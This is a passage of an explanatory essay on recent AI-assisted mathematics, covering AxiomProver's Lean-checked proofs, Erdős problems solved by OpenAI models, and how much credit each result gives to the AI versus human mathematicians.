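The theorem states that, if the abc conjecture is true, almost no primes occur among these coefficients. AxiomProver proved the theorem and two lemmas in Lean under those assumptions. This approach allows a prover to work on subjects that Mathlib does not yet cover, but readers must also trust the assumptions it was given.

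### Are short proofs of little-studied questions minor?

The case for calling the February results minor is strongest for the theorem about primes. Chen and colleagues posed the question themselves and used methods that experts regard as standard. The difficult related questions concern full regularity. For example, Carl Ludwig Siegel's 1964 conjecture that about 39.3% of primes are irregular remains unproved. The new theorem avoids this difficulty by covering only the first part of the range.

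Chow thought there was too little evidence to call Fel's conjecture hard or easy. He half-jokingly compared two ways of doing mathematics to MacGyver, a television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand, and the Borg, a species in *Star Trek* that absorbs everything it meets. Axiom's description sounded to him more like the Borg approach, because it suggested a solution that depends on a large stock of earlier mathematics. The published proof is closer to the MacGyver approach, since it needs only a few ordinary tools.

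Kevin Buzzard's reply applies however easy the mathematics was. He argued that one has to concede that a machine solved the problem without human involvement, and that people now know something they did not seem to know before. That is a good reason to take an interest in the system, but it does not make the theorem important. The claim about new knowledge is also false for the dead-ends problem, because Mirsky already knew the result.

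Chen and colleagues call AxiomProver's reduction in the proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture "the key elusive step that had not been noticed earlier". The reduction also made it possible to state Chen and Gendron's rule for the parity of a k-differential on the sphere much more simply, using Jacobi symbols. The original version required factoring k and sorting its prime factors into two groups.

For each zero or pole, let d be the largest number that divides both k and half its order. The symbol (2/d) is 1 if d leaves a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8, and −1 if it leaves 3 or 5. The parity depends only on whether the number of zeros and poles for which (2/d) differs from (2/k) is odd or even.

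The 5-differential z²(z − 1)⁴(dz)⁵ has zeros of orders 2 and 4 and a pole of order 16. Halving these orders gives 1, 2 and 8, none of which shares a factor with 5, so d is always 1. Since (2/1) = 1 and (2/5) = −1, all three points count. Their number is odd, which agrees with the parity found earlier by counting pairs.

A reformulation that proves a conjecture and simplifies the theorem behind it is real mathematical work, even if the proof takes only a few pages. The reformulation "had not been noticed", but the conjecture had a small audience. Chen and Gendron work in geometry, and there is no record of a number theorist trying the conjecture and failing. A specialist in Jacobi symbols might have found the same step quickly, though nobody can now test this fairly.

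### What AI solved after February

The first later result on a problem with a clear record of failed attempts by experts came in April. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, one of the two people behind the solution of problem 728, gave Erdős problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Each set has a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. The score of {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91.

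Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a higher score than the set of all primes, which scores about 1.64. Erdős had also guessed that the maximum score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set grows. Lichtman tried to prove this too but got stuck. According to Terence Tao, everyone who worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas.

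In both this proof and the Chen–Gendron proof, AI connected a problem with a known tool that people had not thought to use. The difference is that experts in the right field had tried problem 1196. The model's write-up was poor, and Lichtman and Tao had to extract and shorten the argument. They already see other uses for the method, although Tao thinks it is too early to judge its long-term significance.

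In May, an internal OpenAI model solved the unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to the problem.

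Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended such a paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". This would put the result at level 3 on DeepMind's scale of significance. Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result at that level in February. People improved on the counterexample within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

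In August, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a solution to Ehrhart's volume conjecture. Connes's conjecture concerns how far certain algebras determine the groups they come from. Ehrhart's problem is to find the largest convex body whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in its interior. In the plane, the answer is a triangle of area 4.5, such as the one with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). OpenAI's result gives the maximum volume in every dimension.

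According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, and the model formalized each argument in Lean afterwards. Because the model could look for a proof before formalizing it, gaps in Mathlib no longer had to limit the choice of problems.

### Axiom's targets by October

After OpenAI's result in May, Ken Ono told Axios that Axiom's work was "complementary, but different", because Axiom aims to publish journal papers together with machine-checked proofs. Axiom nevertheless began working on more ambitious problems.

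In August, Axiom Math announced a proof of a 2010 conjecture about p(n), the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. The conjecture is that, for each square-free D that leaves remainder 23 on division by 24, p(n) is even infinitely often and odd infinitely often among the whole numbers n of the form (Dm² + 1)/24. For D = 23, taking m = 1, 5 and 7 gives n = 1, 24 and 47, and the values of p(n) are 1, 1,575 and 124,754. Nobody had proved such a result before for any sequence of degree two or higher. AxiomProver checked the proof's central algebraic identities but not its geometry, much as in the Chen–Gendron paper.

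In October, Axiom's mathematicians proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis for all Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize the Riemann zeta function to other number systems. The Riemann hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function on a single line. The mathematicians proved that no zeros lie in a band of width 1/32 along the edge of the region where zeros can occur. The next day, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used their result to make progress on Artin's conjecture about primitive roots, which is a much stronger sign of importance than anything that followed the February papers.

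It is weaker evidence about AxiomProver, though, because Axiom credits this proof to its mathematicians and the Lean version to AxiomProver. Axiom describes most of the twelve papers it lists from August to October in a similar way. It credits the system with developing a new result autonomously only for a paper on the Collatz conjecture.

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. Axiom asked AxiomProver to formalize this theorem and improve it. The system found an explicit lower bound for the proportion and an explicit point from which it holds. The guaranteed proportion is tiny, but it does not shrink as the range of starting values grows.
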